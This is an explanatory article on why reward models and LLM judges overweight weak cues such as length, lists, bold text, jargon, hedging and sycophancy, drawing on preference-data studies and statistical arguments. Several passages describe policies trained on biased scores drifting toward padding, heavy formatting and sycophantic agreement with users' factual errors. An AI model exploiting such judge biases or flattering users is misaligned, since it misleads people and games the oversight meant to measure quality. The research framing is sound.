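# Why reward models and other learned judges overweight weak cues

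## What is a learned judge, and when does it lean on a cue too much?

A learned judge is a model that scores or compares written responses in place of a person. AI developers use such judges because human opinions are slow and expensive to gather, and because nobody has written a formula for a good answer. In training, a judge's scores steer a language model towards some responses and away from others, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In evaluation, a judge compares the answers of two models, and the number of wins determines their ranking. In both cases, a consistent error does more damage than errors that average out. If a judge scores long, bulleted or jargon-heavy answers higher than people would, a model trained on its scores will drift towards that style, and a ranking based on its choices will favour models that already write that way.

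There are two main kinds of learned judge. A reward model learns from records of people's choices to give each response a single score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to say which of two responses is better.

### From a person's choice to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how these labels are usually collected. A labeller reads the prompt and both responses, then marks a preference, often on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have an even number of steps, which rules out a tie. Developers mostly discard the grades and keep only which response won. The label is therefore relative, and both responses may be wrong. Some labels also fail to reflect the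 better response because of error, haste or disagreement between labellers. Researchers call this label noise.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 proposal for analysing paired comparisons, then links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

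The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a labeller preferred answer A to answer B, and a half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives A a predicted probability of winning of 0.69, and the loss on this pair is 0.37. If the labeller had picked B, the loss would have been 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to widen the gap in A's favour. At a gap of 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss doesn't depend on why the labeller preferred A. If A was both clearer and longer,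 raising the scores of long answers lowers the loss on this pair just as well as raising the scores of clear ones. Training needs other pairs to distinguish the effect of clarity from that of length.

An LLM judge skips this procedure. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models. It asks the model to compare two answers, explain itself briefly and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie, and it includes an explicit instruction not to let length influence the decision. The output is a verdict with no underlying score, and whatever weight the verdict gives to length comes from the prompt and from the model's earlier training. That makes an LLM judge harder to diagnose. With a reward model, a researcher who has the preference pairs can check what the labels rewarded. The training data of a commercial language model is mostly secret. (The line between the two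 kinds is blurry, since some developers train language models specifically to judge.)

### What would count as too much

A cue is any measurable property of a response that a judge can use, such as its word count or whether it contains a list. Most of the vocabulary here comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), which studies synthetic data and images rather than judges of text. A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the training label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Word count is presumably very available and factual accuracy much less so.

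Reliance is how far a judge's verdict changes when the cue changes and everything else stays the same. Some reliance is fine. When a weak feature and a strong one are correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier may use the weak one to some degree, so Hermann and colleagues measure bias by subtraction:

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

Their reliance score is specific to a setting with two features, but the same subtraction can be applied to judges. A judge's excess reliance on a cue is its reliance on that cue minus the reliance of the best possible predictor given the same information.

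To work out how much that best predictor would rely on length, we need to distinguish two quantities that people often confuse. Length's marginal predictivity is how well it predicts the labels on its own, and its conditional predictivity is how much it adds for someone who already knows how good the two answers are. A cue can have high marginal predictivity and no conditional predictivity.

In an invented set of 1,000 preference pairs, one answer in each pair is longer than the other. The labellers choose the answer with more correct facts, or pick at random if both have the same number.

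| Pairs in which… | Number | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| the longer answer has more correct facts | 600 | 600 |
| the shorter answer has more correct facts | 200 | 0 |
| both have the same number | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 |

These labellers do not care about length, yet someone who saw only the word counts could pick the longer answer every time and be right on 70% of the pairs. Someone who had counted the correct facts would gain nothing from also learning the word counts, because length is useless within each row of the table. Any reliance on length is therefore excess for a judge that can count correct facts, but not for a judge that can't, since picking the longer answer is the best it can do. The definition includes the phrase "given the same information" because the best predictor depends on what the judge can detect.

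Real judges resemble this example at least in part. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare altered answers with ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times over lost more often than they won. Answers written to be detailed beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. The paper concludes that length affects the judgment mainly through the amount of information an answer carries. Its measure of information rises with word count, so it doesn't fully separate information from length, but a judge that favored length alone would be unlikely to reject the pasted answers.

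This is why a sensible target is usually narrower than "ignore length". *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school maths questions, whose answers can be made shorter or longer and stay correct, and requires only that length not affect the reward when correctness is the same. Even that may be too strict for open-ended questions, because some people want longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 AI responses. Participants who asked for longer answers in their written comments gave length more weight in their ratings, and those who asked for shorter ones gave it less. When labellers have such preferences, length has some conditional predictivity, and a judge that ignored it would predict their choices less well.

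### Why correlation cannot settle the matter

A judge may score longer responses higher in an ordinary sample without relying on length. In the invented data, a flawless fact-counting judge would pick the longer answer about 70% of the time. Accuracy doesn't show whether a judge relies on length either. A judge that counts facts and breaks every tie in favour of the longer answer matches 900 of the 1,000 labels. One that counts facts and breaks ties at random also matches about 900, although it doesn't rely on length.

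Controlling for more variables helps, but only up to a point. Chen and colleagues compared only responses to the same prompt, rated by the same person. Features their survey didn't cover, such as length, were still at least as strongly associated with ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it did cover. But two answers to the same prompt still differ in content, which this comparison doesn't control for.

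Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that correlation between a cue and a label is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label to depend on the cue. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" will then predict a positive review, although replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review just as positive. Now suppose reviewers use "wasn't" as often as "was", whatever their opinion. Neither the verb nor an adjective like "amazing" will then predict on its own whether the review is positive, even though changing "was" to "wasn't", or the adjective to its opposite, reverses the opinion.

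An intervention can show whether a judge relies on a cue. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes the general method, called a stress test, which changes a part of the input that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes. For judges, the test uses a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one response rewritten to differ, as nearly as possible, in only one cue. If the scores differ, the cue is the likely reason.

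In practice, it is hard to make pairs that differ only in the cue. Researchers need thousands of them, so they have a language model do the rewriting, and it tidies up other things as well. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's score depends on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which it presumably should not. One review began with "It" and was full of typos, and the reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. The typo fixes account for the whole 2-point rise, but a simple comparison of the two scores would attribute it to the change in the opening letter.

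Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the new version back into one that begins with "It", the typos stayed fixed, and the score was again −5.6. The comparison that counts is between the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite, and here it gives zero, the right answer. In symbols, let R be the reward and let Re(y, w) be response y rewritten so that the cue is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). For a response that starts out with the cue, the estimated effect is

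R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for one that starts out without it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

RATE averages these differences over a dataset. Reber and colleagues tested it by adding more and more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. As the typos increased, estimates from the raw reviews and from single rewrites fell further below zero, while estimates from double rewrites stayed close to zero. Reber and colleagues also used RATE on several leading reward models of the time and found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses showed. They suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of the plain comparison.

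RATE has a weakness when the cue is length. The proof that it works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward separately from the cue. Fixing typos fits the first assumption because it happens in both directions, but adding facts does not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which uses RATE to build its pairs, includes a sample in which a short sentence on the benefits of exercise grows into a long one that also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol. If a rewriter adds information whenever it lengthens a text and removes it whenever it shortens one, the double rewrite will not cancel the difference, and some of the measured effect of length will be due to content.

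### Comparing the judge with people

RATE estimates how much a cue moves the score. To assess whether that is too much, Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the judge with human judgments. For each of five cues (length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user), they showed each of 100 counterfactual pairs to three human raters and took the majority vote. They then computed two rates. Here, Δs_i is the judge's score for the version of response i with more of the cue, minus its score for the version with less. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of pairs.

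Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δs_i > 0]

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δs_i > 0] − 1[human majority prefers the version with more of the cue] |

The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the judge sides with the cue. An LLM judge gives no scores, so its verdict replaces the sign of Δs_i. A high skew rate is not necessarily a fault, because people may side with the cue just as often, so it is best compared with the human majority's skew rate. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the judge and the majority disagree. It is at least as large as the gap between the two skew rates and can be far larger. If the judge and the majority each side with the cue on half the pairs, but independently of each other, their skew rates match and the miscalibration rate is around 50%.

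Not all of that disagreement is the judge's error. The raters could answer "Tie", but the formula has no separate value for ties. The raters also often disagreed with one another, and the published agreement rate implies that only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority were unanimous. When raters split two to one, three other raters might easily have voted the other way, so even an excellent judge would show some miscalibration.

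A judge amplifies a cue when the cue moves its verdicts more than it moves the choices of the people the judge stands in for. Bharadwaj and colleagues found such a gap for several of their five cues. A judge relies on a cue too much when it follows the cue more than the best possible predictor of people's choices would. That predictor may itself follow a cue more consistently than people do, so a judge can amplify a cue without relying on it too much.

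The word is also commonly used for a later effect on the policy, the model that writes responses. Developers use a judge's scores to train the policy or to select among its outputs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) separates two stages. A bias enters the reward when the judge learns from human choices, and optimisation against that fixed reward then makes the favoured behaviour more common. The second stage does not require a faulty judge. If people mildly prefer longer answers and a judge reproduces that preference exactly, a policy trained hard on its scores can still become long-winded. A judge can also overweight length when no policy is involved.

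## How much more do judges follow such cues than the people who labelled the data?

Reward models choose padded answers and jargon much more often than people do, but choose lists about as often. The best evidence comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who showed judges and people the same counterfactual pairs. Other studies of length and formatting cover more judges and more data, but they mostly compare a judge with its training labels or with a neutral 50%, which makes any gap harder to interpret.

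### Five cues on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs from the public Skywork collection. They also tested three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For length, structure and jargon, they used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language technology. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote them. Crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom cast the three votes on each pair, except on vagueness, where the questions required expertise, so the researchers voted themselves.

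The table gives averages over the four reward models.

| Cue | Reward models choose the version with more of it | People choose it | Reward model and human majority disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 26–44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | probably under 25% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly under 50% | about 50% | 40.6% |

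The entries for disagreement on length and people's rate on vagueness are inferred from the study's overall averages (39.4% disagreement, and a 20.5-point gap between the rates for reward models and people).

The gap is about 26 points for both length and jargon. Reward models favoured the longer version, while people mostly chose the shorter one. Both preferred plain wording to jargon, but reward models chose it only slightly more than half the time, compared with four times out of five for people. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap, because the human percentages have a margin of error of at most ten points either way. Those percentages match counts of 30 out of 89 pairs for length and 19 out of 91 for jargon, counting only pairs with a clear majority.

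The reward models disagreed with people on more than 50% of the pairs. Choosing the jargon-heavy version at random 47.5% of the time would produce disagreement on about 49%. On this evidence, the models do no better than chance at predicting which uses of jargon people will tolerate.

The reward models' choices differed from people's much less often for structure, on only 12.6% of the pairs. But always choosing the structured version would have differed from people's choices even less often, on 10.5% of the pairs, because people chose it so consistently. The reward models match people's overall preference for lists, but we can't tell from this test whether they can identify the cases in which people prefer prose.

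Reward models chose the more sycophantic answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time, while the LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The LLM judges also chose the vaguer answer much more often than people did. Although reward models and people chose the sycophantic answer at similar overall rates, they disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs, but the raters often disagreed with each other on these pairs too.

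The pairs don't perfectly isolate the cues they are meant to test. For length, GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which almost guarantees padding. People's preference for the shorter version therefore reflects a dislike of padding, and we can't tell whether they would also dislike an answer that is longer because it contains more information. For vagueness, the paper's main example compares a specific answer in prose with a vague one in a bulleted list, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. The paper's authors rated the vagueness pairs themselves, so they knew what the experiment was for.

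### What the training labels rewarded

The crowd workers did not label the training data, so a difference between their choices and the reward models' does not show that the models differ from their training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also examined a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs. They treat the labels as human choices, although people did not make all of them. When only one response was structured, it was labelled as better 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled as better 54.4% of the time.

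The reward models chose structured answers exactly as often as the crowd workers did, which was well above the rate in the labels (65.5%). They chose jargon far more often than the crowd workers did, but at a lower rate than in the labels (54.4%). The rates in the labels aren't directly comparable with those from counterfactual pairs, because the two responses in a training pair differ in many ways at once. A structured answer can lose because it is wrong, which pulls its winning rate towards 50%, whereas little else should differ in a counterfactual pair. Even so, the figures don't fit the idea that reward models simply exaggerate each preference in the labels.

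The study also reports correlations, and its headline figures are easy to misread. Each is a point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to a number and a yes-or-no outcome. The number is the difference between two responses in the cue, such as the difference in their length, and the outcome is which response won. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated it in three settings:

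- for the raters' choices on the counterfactual pairs, where it averages −0.12 over the five cues
- for a reward model's choices on the same pairs, where it averages +0.36
- for the labels in the 2,500 training pairs, where it is positive for structure and jargon

The reward model's average of 0.36 shows a preference for the cues, while people's average of −0.12 shows a slight preference against them. Tripling people's preferences would have given −0.36. The people also voted on rewritten answers and did not provide the reward model's training labels, so dividing 0.36 by 0.12 doesn't show that the cues predict the model's choices three times as well as they predict those labels.

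The averages also combine very different cues. If a cue is either present or absent and the order of the two responses is random, a winning rate of p corresponds to a correlation of 2p − 1. By that conversion, the raters' correlation was about +0.79 for structure and −0.58 for jargon, both far from the average of −0.12.

Length is the most puzzling case. The correlation was −0.09 for the raters and +0.67 for the reward model. (The correlation can be that high when the skew rate is only 60.1% because it gives more weight to pairs that differ greatly in length. It also seems to come from a single reward model, while the skew rate is an average over four.) The correlation in the training labels was close to the raters' figure, so the labels seem to have hardly favoured longer answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies subtle patterns in the data, but magnifying a correlation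 that is near zero or slightly negative would not produce a strong preference for length. Either length predicts the labels after controlling for other properties, or the preference comes at least partly from something other than the labels.

### Length in earlier reward models

In other preference data, longer answers do win more often. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, starting each time from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, a language model was told to write a good reply and a bad one, and the reply meant to be good was labelled as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

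For each dataset, they worked out how often a rule of always picking the longer answer would match the label. They then had a language model generate eight answers to the same prompt and measured the correlation between the answers' lengths and their scores. To put the two results on one scale, suppose that length and score follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. The longer of two answers then gets the higher score with probability

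1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Dataset | Longer answer wins in the labels | Correlation of score with length | Longer answer scores higher (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 73% |

The conversion is rough, and the generated answers are not the labelled pairs, but the gap is largest on WebGPT, where length predicts the labels worst. WebGPT is also the only one of the three datasets in which people compared answers specifically to label them. Length is a similarly weak predictor of human labels in other datasets. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites estimates that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of the labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of people's ratings of chatbots.

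One experiment by Singhal and colleagues suggests that quality alone doesn't explain why the longer answers scored higher. They added training pairs in which an answer to the prompt beat an answer to some other prompt, which teaches relevance and has no direct connection with length. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy at predicting the labels went from 61.5% to 62.5%. The correlation also fell on Stack and RLCD, again with no loss of accuracy. So these reward models could predict the labels just as well while relying much less on length, which means at least some of the original reliance was excess.

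An imbalance in the labels isn't the whole cause either. In another experiment, the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but the reward model, without length as a cue and with fewer pairs to learn from, predicted people's preferences with only 52.6% accuracy, hardly better than guessing.

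To find out how the link with length arises, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs of responses during training. After each pass through the data except the first, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score, and they averaged these gaps for each pair. Most of the averages were close to zero, meaning that the reward models never learned to separate the two responses confidently. When the pairs were grouped by average gap, the share in which the preferred response was the longer one rose steadily with the gap. The preferred response was usually longer in pairs that a reward model got confidently right and shorter in pairs that it got confidently wrong, so the longer response usually scored higher in both cases. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

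Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is the right one, has a disproportionate effect on training. The confident mistakes are the most suggestive evidence, because in them reward models favour the longer answer even though the training labels favour the shorter one. They are not quite proof, because a judge that scored only quality would also seem to favour length if good answers tend to be long and labellers sometimes pick the worse answer by mistake.

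After reinforcement learning on the WebGPT scores, the policy's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward also rose, but only 2% of the increase remained when Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, whose answers had less room to grow because they were already near the length limit.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, a panel of LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. Those judges may have had a length bias too, but the comparison reflects poorly on the reward model either way.

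### Formatting, and how little data it takes

Formatting is harder to study than length because many datasets contain little of it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared the formatting of preferred and rejected answers. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 38.8% of the answers that people preferred contained a list, against 31.7% of those they rejected. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. In data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 is the judge, 61.7% of preferred answers and 50.0% of rejected ones contained a list, and 42.8% and 16.8% contained bold. GPT-4's choices are therefore more strongly associated with formatting than people's, especially for bold. But the two sets contain different answers from different models, and a model that writes better answers may also use more bold.

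Their next test avoids that problem. They collected answers that used a particular format and paired each with a copy that had only the formatting removed, which gave 200 pairs per format. Six of the seven judges they tested chose the bold version at least 77.5% of the time, and one of those six chose it 99.25% of the time. The judges chose the version with lists between 50% and 93.5% of the time, with GPT-4 Turbo at about 76%.

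Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, which is right only if formatting has no value to readers. No people voted on these pairs, but the crowd workers in the five-cue study chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. If they had preferred these lists as often, GPT-4 Turbo's 76% would be lower than the human rate. It is safer to read these figures as showing how much judges rely on formatting, and to leave open whether they rely on it too much.

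FsfairX, a reward model and one of the seven judges, was trained on 700,000 pairs of responses with only small imbalances in bold text and emojis, yet its choices were very lopsided. In the training data, bold text appeared in 2.4% of preferred responses and 1.7% of rejected ones, but FsfairX chose the bold version in 95.5% of test pairs. Emojis appeared in 0.49% of preferred responses and 0.61% of rejected ones, and FsfairX chose the version with emojis in only 15% of test pairs.

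To see how much data it takes to create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every pair that contained the format. They then added a few pairs in which a response with the format beat the same response without it, trained a new 8-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on the 200 pairs.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
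|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested alone | 79.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% of it is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is at most about 100. About 100 pairs were enough to make a reward model with no preference for or against lists choose them more than 70% of the time.

This result shows how quickly a reward model learns a format and applies it to new answers, but it doesn't show that the model overweighted a weak cue. The experimenters had deleted all other pairs with lists, so the added pairs were the only evidence about lists in the data, and the list won in every one of them. The best possible predictor would also follow a cue that is rare but always right. The speed of learning is still worrying, because a few hundred pairs in real data could easily share a format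 by accident. Policies trained on the biased scores used more bold text and more lists, most of all when they kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training.

In the top row of the table, the reward model chose the bold version 57.5% of the time, even though its training data contained no bold responses. With 200 pairs, that is only just distinguishable from 50%, so it may be due to chance. If the preference is real, it didn't come from bold text in the preference labels.

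### How current reward models stand

Many reward models still do badly when style and substance conflict. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many score close to chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to set style against substance. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar test from Chatbot Arena votes. It keeps only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting.

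Selecting test pairs by outcome in this way makes them harder for any judge. In the invented set of 1,000 pairs, the fact-counting judge ignores length and matches about 90% of the labels. On the 300 pairs that the shorter answer won, it matches only 83%, because those pairs include the ties that happened to be labelled in favour of the shorter answer. A low score on such a test therefore overstates a judge's reliance on length, though a score near chance would still be hard to explain by selection alone.

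*One Bias After Another* tests for length more directly, in five reward models. One is from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, a small language model by current standards. The other four are newer and close to the top of a standard leaderboard, and their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. For each grade-school maths question, the researchers prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words on average, a correct one of about 171 and a wordy rewrite of the correct one of about 477. A reward model that scores only correctness should rate the two correct versions above the wrong answer equally often.

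| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Wordy correct answer beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they are of similar length, and it looks accurate when the correct answer is wordy only because it picks the longer one. The accuracy of the four newer models instead falls by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer is wordy, which leaves AllenAI-Llama-8B not far above chance. The paper attributes this to data curation that overcorrected for length and biased the models against longer answers.

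Some of the penalty for wordiness may be deserved. The 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the wordy versions could have introduced mistakes, and the five-cue study found that people dislike padding too. But these reward models often prefer a wrong answer to a wordy correct one, which presumably few people would do.

On ordinary answers, the newer models' scores appear to be much less correlated with length than their predecessors' were. The researchers generated 64 answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set. For the four newer models, the average correlation was between −0.06 and +0.13 on general instructions and between −0.02 and +0.03 on maths. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 using a similar measure, but with different prompts and answers. By the conversion formula above, a correlation of 0.13 means that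 the longer answer gets the higher score about 54% of the time, slightly below the rate at which people choose it in Chatbot Arena.

When the researchers instead pooled the responses to all the prompts in RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the correlations between length and score for the same four models ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. These figures can mislead because they also reflect differences between prompts. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to attract high scores, the correlation will be positive even if length has no effect on the judge's task, which is to choose between two answers to the same prompt.

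Other cues have had less attention, and the newer models are sometimes worse on them than the old one, most clearly on hedging. When "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" was added to the start of a correct answer, accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 9 points for DeBERTa and by 23 to 31 points for the newer models. In another comparison, both versions gave the same wrong answer and only one hedged, so the hedged version was more honest. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose it 0.7% of the time. There is no human baseline for these pairs, and people may well prefer confident answers too, but a preference that strong leaves almost no room for other features of the answers to affect the choice.

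When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly, the newer models also favoured the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 58% of cases, and DeBERTa did so in 63%. This is compatible with the finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that reward models are no more sycophantic than people, because the two studies measure different behaviour. Their five-cue study rewrote answers to opinionated questions in a more agreeable tone. Here, agreement means endorsing a factual error, so the right rate is zero whatever people would have chosen.

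People would struggle to notice the last cue, which is how typical a response's phrasing is of a particular language model. The researchers measured this by comparing how probable a response was under one language model with how probable it was under nine others, then correlated the result with each reward model's scores. The correlations were mostly weak, around 0.1 in absolute value, but for text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they were positive for all five reward models and ranged from 0.18 to 0.37. Text of that kind may simply be better. The researchers held quality fixed for the maths answers but not here, so the correlation alone can't show whether the reward models are responding to the phrasing or the content.

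## How much of the gap would a perfect learner also show?

A perfect learner would show part of the gap, and perhaps all of it for some cues. A perfect learner here is a judge whose predicted probabilities are exactly right, given what it can detect in the two answers. It can pick the answer with the cue much more often than people do, because it has to choose one answer even when people are split. It can also look biased because people make mistakes when they vote, or because researchers test it on pairs unlike the ones it learned from. These effects may explain some striking results about formatting, but they do not easily explain why reward models favour padded answers that most people reject.

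### Naming a winner turns a slight preference into a constant one

Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A calibrated judge, meaning one whose probabilities match how often people choose each answer, gives the longer answer a probability of 0.55. In the Bradley–Terry model, its score advantage is the log-odds of that probability:

log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

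The judge has learned the preference exactly. But if a researcher records only which answer scores higher, the longer one wins every time. The skew rate is then 100% for the judge and 55% for people, and the correlation between length and winning is 1.00 for the judge and 0.10 for people.

Always picking the longer answer is also the most accurate strategy. It matches 55% of people's choices, whereas picking the longer answer in a random 55% of pairs would match only 50.5%. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) makes the same argument with photographs of health workers. If there are twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the photographs tells them apart, the most accurate classifier labels everyone a nurse. A classifier that randomly guesses "nurse" two-thirds of the time keeps the two-to-one ratio but makes more mistakes.

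This effect is strongest in counterfactual pairs, because they remove other differences that could decide the choice. Suppose differences in quality add a normally distributed amount to the score gap, with mean zero and standard deviation s. A calibrated judge then picks the longer answer with probability Φ(0.20/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 58% if s is 1, as it might be for ordinary pairs, and 98% if s is 0.1, as it might be for pairs that differ in little except length. People choose the longer answer 54% or 55% of the time in both cases.

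The lopsided results for the reward model FsfairX look much less alarming when compared with what a perfect learner would do. Its training data favoured bold text only slightly. If no pair had bold text in both responses, the bold response won 59% of the pairs in which only one had it. A perfect learner with no other information would pick the bold response every time, and FsfairX nearly did. By the same reasoning, responses with emojis won about 45% of the time, so a perfect learner would never pick them, and FsfairX seldom did.

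Most judges have some evidence of quality, just not very much. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, work out what the optimal classifier does in that situation. An item belongs to class 1 with probability p\* and otherwise to class 0. Its features follow a normal distribution around a different mean in each class, and D is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. Bias amplification, B, is the share of items that the classifier puts in class 1 minus the share that belongs there. Their Proposition 1 gives it for the optimal classifier:

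B = 1 − p\* − (1 − p\*) Φ(β + D/2) − p\* Φ(β − D/2), where β = −(1/D) log(p\* / (1 − p\*))

In their example, three quarters of the items belong to class 1 and the means are only half a standard deviation apart. By the formula, the classifier puts about 99% of items in class 1. The class shares alone favour class 1 by log-odds of 1.10. The features of a class 0 item shift the log-odds towards class 0 by only 0.13 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so they outweigh the class shares for about 3% of class 0 items. If the means are three standard deviations apart, the classifier puts 76% of items in class 1, close to the true share. If the classes are equally common, there is no amplification, however far apart the means are.

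Leino and colleagues call this kind of bias unavoidable, because any correction would make the classifier less accurate. The bias also appears in real data that only roughly fits their assumptions. In a dataset on drug consumption, 78% of people belonged to the larger class, and a simple classifier assigned about 90% to it.

To apply the formula to length, let class 1 be the pairs that the longer answer wins. The longer answer won 55.7% of pairs in the WebGPT comparisons, and the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained matched 61.5% of the labels. An optimal classifier with that accuracy (D of about 0.54) would pick the longer answer 67% of the time. The correlation between length and score implied a rate of 76% for the actual reward model. On this rough calculation, a perfect learner with equally poor information would show a little over half of the 20-point gap between the reward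 model and the labels. A perfect learner with enough information to be right 84% of the time would pick the longer answer in only 57% of pairs, because it would rarely have to rely on length.

Majority voting among human raters has a milder version of the same effect. If each person has a 55% chance of choosing the longer answer, the majority of three will choose it 57.5% of the time. A judge that learns from majority votes should therefore give length a log-odds advantage of 0.30 instead of 0.20. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair. The model trained on majority choices gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for the model trained on every individual vote.

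### Mistakes in human votes make the judge look more biased

Code each label as +1 if the first answer won and −1 if the second did, and suppose the two are equally common. Now flip a random fraction e of the labels. Each flip reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the correlation with the cue, while the overall spread of the labels stays the same. The correlation therefore shrinks:

correlation with flipped labels = (1 − 2e) × correlation with correct labels

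If raters get 25% of the labels wrong in this way, a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.20. A judge that makes no mistakes still shows 0.40, so it appears to rely on the cue twice as much as people do. Taking the majority vote of three such raters narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the majority is still wrong about 16% of the time and the correlation falls to 0.28.

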